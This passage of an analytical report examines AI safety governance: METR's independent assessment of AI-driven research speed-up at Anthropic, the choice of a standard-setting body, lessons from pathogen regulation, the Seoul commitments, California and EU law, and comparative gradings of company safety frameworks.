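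Evaluators' reliance on AI companies makes independence hard to achieve. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR, and it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 model under an unpaid agreement. But AI companies give METR access to their models and free use of them, and an evaluator that annoys a company could lose both.

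An outside evaluator may have to take much of what a company provides on trust. METR (2026) says its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

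Deeper access would help evaluators, but it makes confidentiality harder to protect. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds the secrets of several AI companies will attract more capable attackers.

Anthropic has since partly met the 2024 recommendation. In October 2026 it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In its policy, Anthropic promises outside review of its risk reports once it meets the threshold for automated research, and it has now met that threshold. Since April 2026, it has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewer, so management no longer decides alone. However, the reviewers examine Anthropic's overall case for safety, which is a looser check than verifying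 every test result from ASL-3 upwards.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal data on training, and time with researchers who could explain the figures. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

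Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that help from AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current speed-up. Brinsa and Lorica (2026) report in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the published figures vary widely.

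| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark scores with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| One indicator in Anthropic's private August risk report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic staff's informal estimates of their own work | About 12 times |

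The staff estimates are high partly because they measure speed on individual tasks rather than overall research progress. A researcher who writes code twelve times faster may still have to wait for a training run. METR treated these figures as very loose evidence, but a company eager to impress investors might have promoted them.

METR's most useful finding came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa writes, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that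 they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers could not have discovered from the public report.

Readers cannot check most of METR's own reasoning either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and say where the important redactions were, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. The missing evidence bears on whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that it had, but noted that METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI had been redacted. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the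 assessment and had not seen the full version.

Outside assessments need not be redacted this heavily. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it states that, apart from what is noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The later assessment covered how Anthropic makes progress, which its competitors would like to know. Outside verification may therefore be least transparent on the threshold that Anthropic now says it has met.

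The review also came late, as METR published its doubts on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models in question. If a company has to stop when a model crosses a threshold, an auditor who reports months later can correct the record but cannot prevent the model's use in the meantime. METR's findings would be more useful for enforcement if evaluators saw the evidence as the company produced it, which the new employee-like access might allow.

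Someone other than METR could also read the redacted evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but argues that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

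## Who should set the standard, and how do company policies measure up?

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung noted in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) that there is no universal standard for how much AI risk is acceptable, so each developer decides for itself. Anderson-Samways and colleagues offered their own numerical limits as a starting point, but thought that a standard-setting body should eventually write thresholds for the whole industry. Their candidates were DSIT in Britain, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

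Their first reason was that evaluators are more likely to agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold if they all use the same clear definition. Their second was that, because AI companies are racing each other, one company's strict threshold may achieve little unless its competitors adopt it too.

The powers a standard-setting body needs depend on which of these reasons applies. A body that only has to supply a definition needs expertise and a good reputation, but one that has to stop companies from undercutting each other also needs a way to make them comply.

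### Can an industry body hold companies to a standard?

The Frontier Model Forum could plausibly write the definition, since its founders build the models and run many of the tests. Dealing with competition would be much harder, because the Forum cannot bind companies that have not joined, and a member that finds a threshold too expensive can leave. Members also have a reason to settle on a threshold that the least cautious of them will accept.

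Anthropic's recent history suggests this problem is serious. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause, citing competition. According to GovAI, the promise had been conditional since the second version of the policy, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies by a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally.

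Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have expressed support for a possible pause. But according to the Institute, they would want well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. They have not said what would trigger the pause or who would decide that it could end. An association of mostly American companies could answer those questions for its members, but it could not bring in Chinese developers.

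Voluntary standards sometimes spread. Eleven companies followed Anthropic in publishing a framework, and GovAI notes that these documents became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. However, the practice of publishing a framework spread without any particular level of strictness, and GovAI worries that weaker promises could spread in the same way.

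A government body would not automatically do better. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, and DSIT described its own guidance as a menu. Neither could make competitors comply without a law requiring it, and a national law has limited reach over developers abroad. The 2024 report treats government and industry bodies as alternatives, but whether the body can enforce its standards matters more. GovAI similarly argues that if Anthropic believes the problem is one of collective action, it should campaign harder for regulation.

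GovAI thinks that frameworks must keep changing as AI does, and that the industry should not commit to one approach too soon, though Anderson-Samways and his co-authors asked only for a plan of work that would lead to standards "eventually". A common threshold set at the wrong level would spread one mistake to every company. That is a good argument for revising standards often but a weaker one for letting each company choose its own, since companies have commercial reasons to raise their thresholds.

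### Lessons from pathogens

*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) had already examined a regulator with strong enforcement powers, the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls work with a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States. Laboratories must register with one of two government agencies before handling anything on the list, and must renew their registration every three years. Registration involves FBI background checks and an inspection. Inspectors can also arrive unannounced.

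The programme covers research as well as later use, because a pathogen can escape or reach people who would misuse it while scientists are still studying it. Someone could likewise steal an AI model before its release. Anderson-Samways and Acharya therefore saw the programme as a good precedent for licensing AI development, provided that only high-risk work needed a licence.

Their evidence that the programme works is encouraging but limited. By 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, it had suspended or revoked the registration of about ten. By late 2021 it had also prevented about ten potentially hazardous experiments. These figures show that officials used their powers, but not how many accidents they prevented. Three former officials told the authors that registration was very effective, but all three had been inspectors for the programme, so they may have been inclined to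 think well of it.

The programme uses its own experts for inspections rather than outsiders. Anderson-Samways and Acharya thought that outside scientists could usefully advise the inspectors or check their work, but saw no clear case for having them replace the inspectors. They warned that relying on in-house experts would be harder for AI, because governments have struggled to hire people with the right skills. If governments cannot hire them, private evaluators such as METR will have to do much of the work without an inspector's legal powers.

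Anderson-Samways and Acharya mainly criticised the programme for relying on a list. Lists make the rules clear, require less expertise from inspectors, and keep people from forgetting important steps. But this list covers only pathogens already known to be dangerous. It leaves out those that scientists might engineer to be worse, which the authors considered the greatest biological threat. Canada requires a licence for all potentially dangerous pathogen research, including work on engineered organisms. Applicants must assess the risks of their own project and explain how they will control them. Canada also keeps a list, with stricter rules for the pathogens on it. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommended a similar mixture for AI.

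This creates a difficulty for the common thresholds that Anderson-Samways and his colleagues proposed three months later. A threshold precise enough for every evaluator to apply in the same way works much like an entry on a list, and it suits well-understood dangers. Even informed experts disagree about the risk from a pathogen that does not exist yet, and they will probably disagree about future AI models too. A standard-setting body could write precise thresholds for known dangers, but it would have to judge the rest case by case, and evaluators may never reach the level of agreement on those cases hoped for in the 2024 report.

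*Catching bugs* suggests that where risk assessment is too unreliable, it may be necessary to slow or pause AI development, or to invest in safety, until better methods exist. However, neither NIST nor the Frontier Model Forum could order a pause.

### Searching for a model regulator

*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) came out three weeks after the 2024 report and looked for other regulators worth studying. Earlier researchers had mostly chosen their examples by intuition, but this team searched all US federal agencies for which it could find data and compared them on five qualities that an AI regulator might need.

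| Quality | How the team measured it |
|---|---|
| Strictness | Number of restrictive terms in the agency's regulations |
| Expertise | Share of staff with a doctorate or higher |
| Enforcement against powerful companies | Number and size of large fines since 2000 on companies now in the S&P 500 |
| Use of risk assessment | Number of related terms in the regulations |
| Attention to uncertainty | Number of related terms in the regulations |

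The Environmental Protection Agency came first, scoring 1 on a combined scale from 0 to 1. The Federal Reserve came second with 0.54, and the average agency scored 0.03. Several other financial regulators also did well. Experts the team interviewed added that many environmental rules, such as those on pollutants that may cause cancer, deal with very uncertain or infrequent risks.

These measures are crude. An agency with a long rulebook can score well on word counts whether or not its rules work. The Food and Drug Administration ranked at the bottom for attention to uncertainty, although it has to decide whether new medicines are safe. The team also tried to measure a sixth quality, a focus on unlikely but disastrous events, but gave up because it could not get valid results. The results therefore don't cover the quality that matters most for catastrophic risks from AI. Anderson-Samways and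 colleagues called the results suggestions for further study, not endorsements.

Judging by the measures they chose, Anderson-Samways and his co-authors want a regulator that knows the subject, imposes real restrictions, copes with uncertainty and can punish large companies. The Frontier Model Forum might know the subject, but it would struggle to punish the companies that fund it.

### What companies promised in Seoul

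On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France. The report on responsible scaling came out ten weeks before the announcement, so comparing the two texts does not show what Anderson-Samways thinks of the Commitments.

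Some of the promises are close to what he and his co-authors asked for. Under AGORA's text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies must set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They must explain how they chose these thresholds, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. If a company cannot keep the risk below its threshold, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

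The Commitments also address how much risk may remain once safeguards are working, which the 2024 report left open. A company may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below its threshold. But the Commitments contain no numbers. Each company still sets its own threshold, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and can define it by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways.

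Companies agree to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, the details that they cannot publish, but the phrase "as appropriate" weakens this promise too. Unlike the 2024 report, the Commitments set no threshold at which a company must alert the authorities, and no deadline.

The Commitments are even weaker on outside checks. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", and must explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess their risks, their framework and their compliance with it. A company could meet the requirement to explain by stating that it involves no outsiders. The signatories also committed to external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, but they did not commit to letting those outsiders verify the company's conclusions. This falls well short of the audits that the 2024 report recommended.

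The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not even published the frameworks they promised, more than a year after the deadline. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is also in tension with its promise not to deploy a model whose risks it cannot control. The Commitments allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, which Anthropic did. It is less clear that they allow a company to stop promising the outcome itself.

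At the summit, 27 countries also agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. This was close to the common standard that Anderson-Samways and his co-authors wanted, and it would have covered more than one country. But the countries agreed only to develop thresholds, and agreeing on where to set them is much harder.

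### What the law now requires

Legislators have since made parts of these frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also requires them to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk, which GovAI compares to Anthropic's own risk reports. New York and Illinois have passed related laws.

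SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to ignore its own policy, but the company still writes the policy. A developer with vague or lenient thresholds may find the law easier to obey than one with strict thresholds. The law therefore does little about the competition problem, and could encourage companies to promise less. It also requires developers to describe how they use third parties for outside checks, which is close to the wording from Seoul.

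The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign agree to define measurable levels of risk, decide in advance which risks are acceptable and, with some exceptions, use independent evaluators. This covers much of what the 2024 report recommended, except that companies still choose the level of acceptable risk and don't have to express it as a yearly probability.

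Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Foreign companies that want European customers have to comply too. Of the bodies that could now set a common threshold, the Commission is therefore best placed to make competitors respect it, although the 2024 report did not suggest the Commission for this role.

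The United States has no equivalent federal law, although members of Congress have proposed licensing and testing schemes. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined a framework that would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. This requirement resembles the registration of laboratories in the pathogen programme. The senators' 2025 bill would instead have the Energy Department evaluate advanced models.

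### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Without a common standard, anyone comparing companies has to choose criteria. Alaga and colleagues proposed seven, each graded from A to F. The criteria cover whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. They published only invented sample grades and acknowledged that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively.

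Others have graded real companies, with very different results. The oldest scores in the table come from the Leverhulme Centre's 2023 review, in which Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies with the British government's full list of 42 practices. In 2026 another group of researchers scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute's grades come from a panel of experts, and the table includes only the grades for safety frameworks.

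| | Government practices, 2023 | 65 criteria, 2026 | Expert panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 74% | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 48% | 21% | C- |
| Lowest score | 48% (Meta) | 8% (Cohere) | F (DeepSeek and Mistral) |

The 2023 and 2026 reviews used different standards, so the drop of more than half in Anthropic's score does not mean its policy became that much worse. The 2023 review covered practices such as labelling AI-generated material and protecting data, many of which have little to do with a safety framework, and its standard partly reflected what companies already did. The later review's 65 criteria describe what mature industries do, and the researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets. The companies' median score was 18%.

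The percentages also measure different things. In 2023 a company received two points for each practice it met and one for each it "maybe" met. Anthropic's 82% was 69 points out of 84, which it could have earned by clearly meeting only 27 of the 42 practices and possibly meeting the other 15. Amazon's 58% could also include many doubtful cases. On the 65 criteria, graders used a finer scale, gave some criteria more weight than others and marked companies down for phrases such as "may consider".

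Even graders who start from similar criteria can reach different results. The Future of Life Institute's panel used indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, under the same four headings as the 65 criteria: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. But each panel member decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades. The panel ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Meta scored one percentage point higher on the 65 criteria. The panel also gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, largely because of the Chinese regulations that apply to them, although neither had published a framework. The researchers who used the 65 criteria scored only published frameworks, so they could not have graded either company.

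Anthropic comes first in all three rankings, which makes them somewhat more informative than the scores. Its position may partly reflect how much it publishes, because all the graders relied heavily on company documents. The 65-criteria study also assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, before the company dropped its pause commitment. Its researchers' organisation had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%.

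None of the twelve frameworks stated both the severity and the probability of the risks the company would accept, which Anderson-Samways and his co-authors had asked for two years earlier. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute likewise advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and OpenAI to promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses a threshold.

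A high score would not show that a company had set its thresholds at the right level. A framework earns credit under the 65 criteria for defining a threshold clearly, even if that threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before release.
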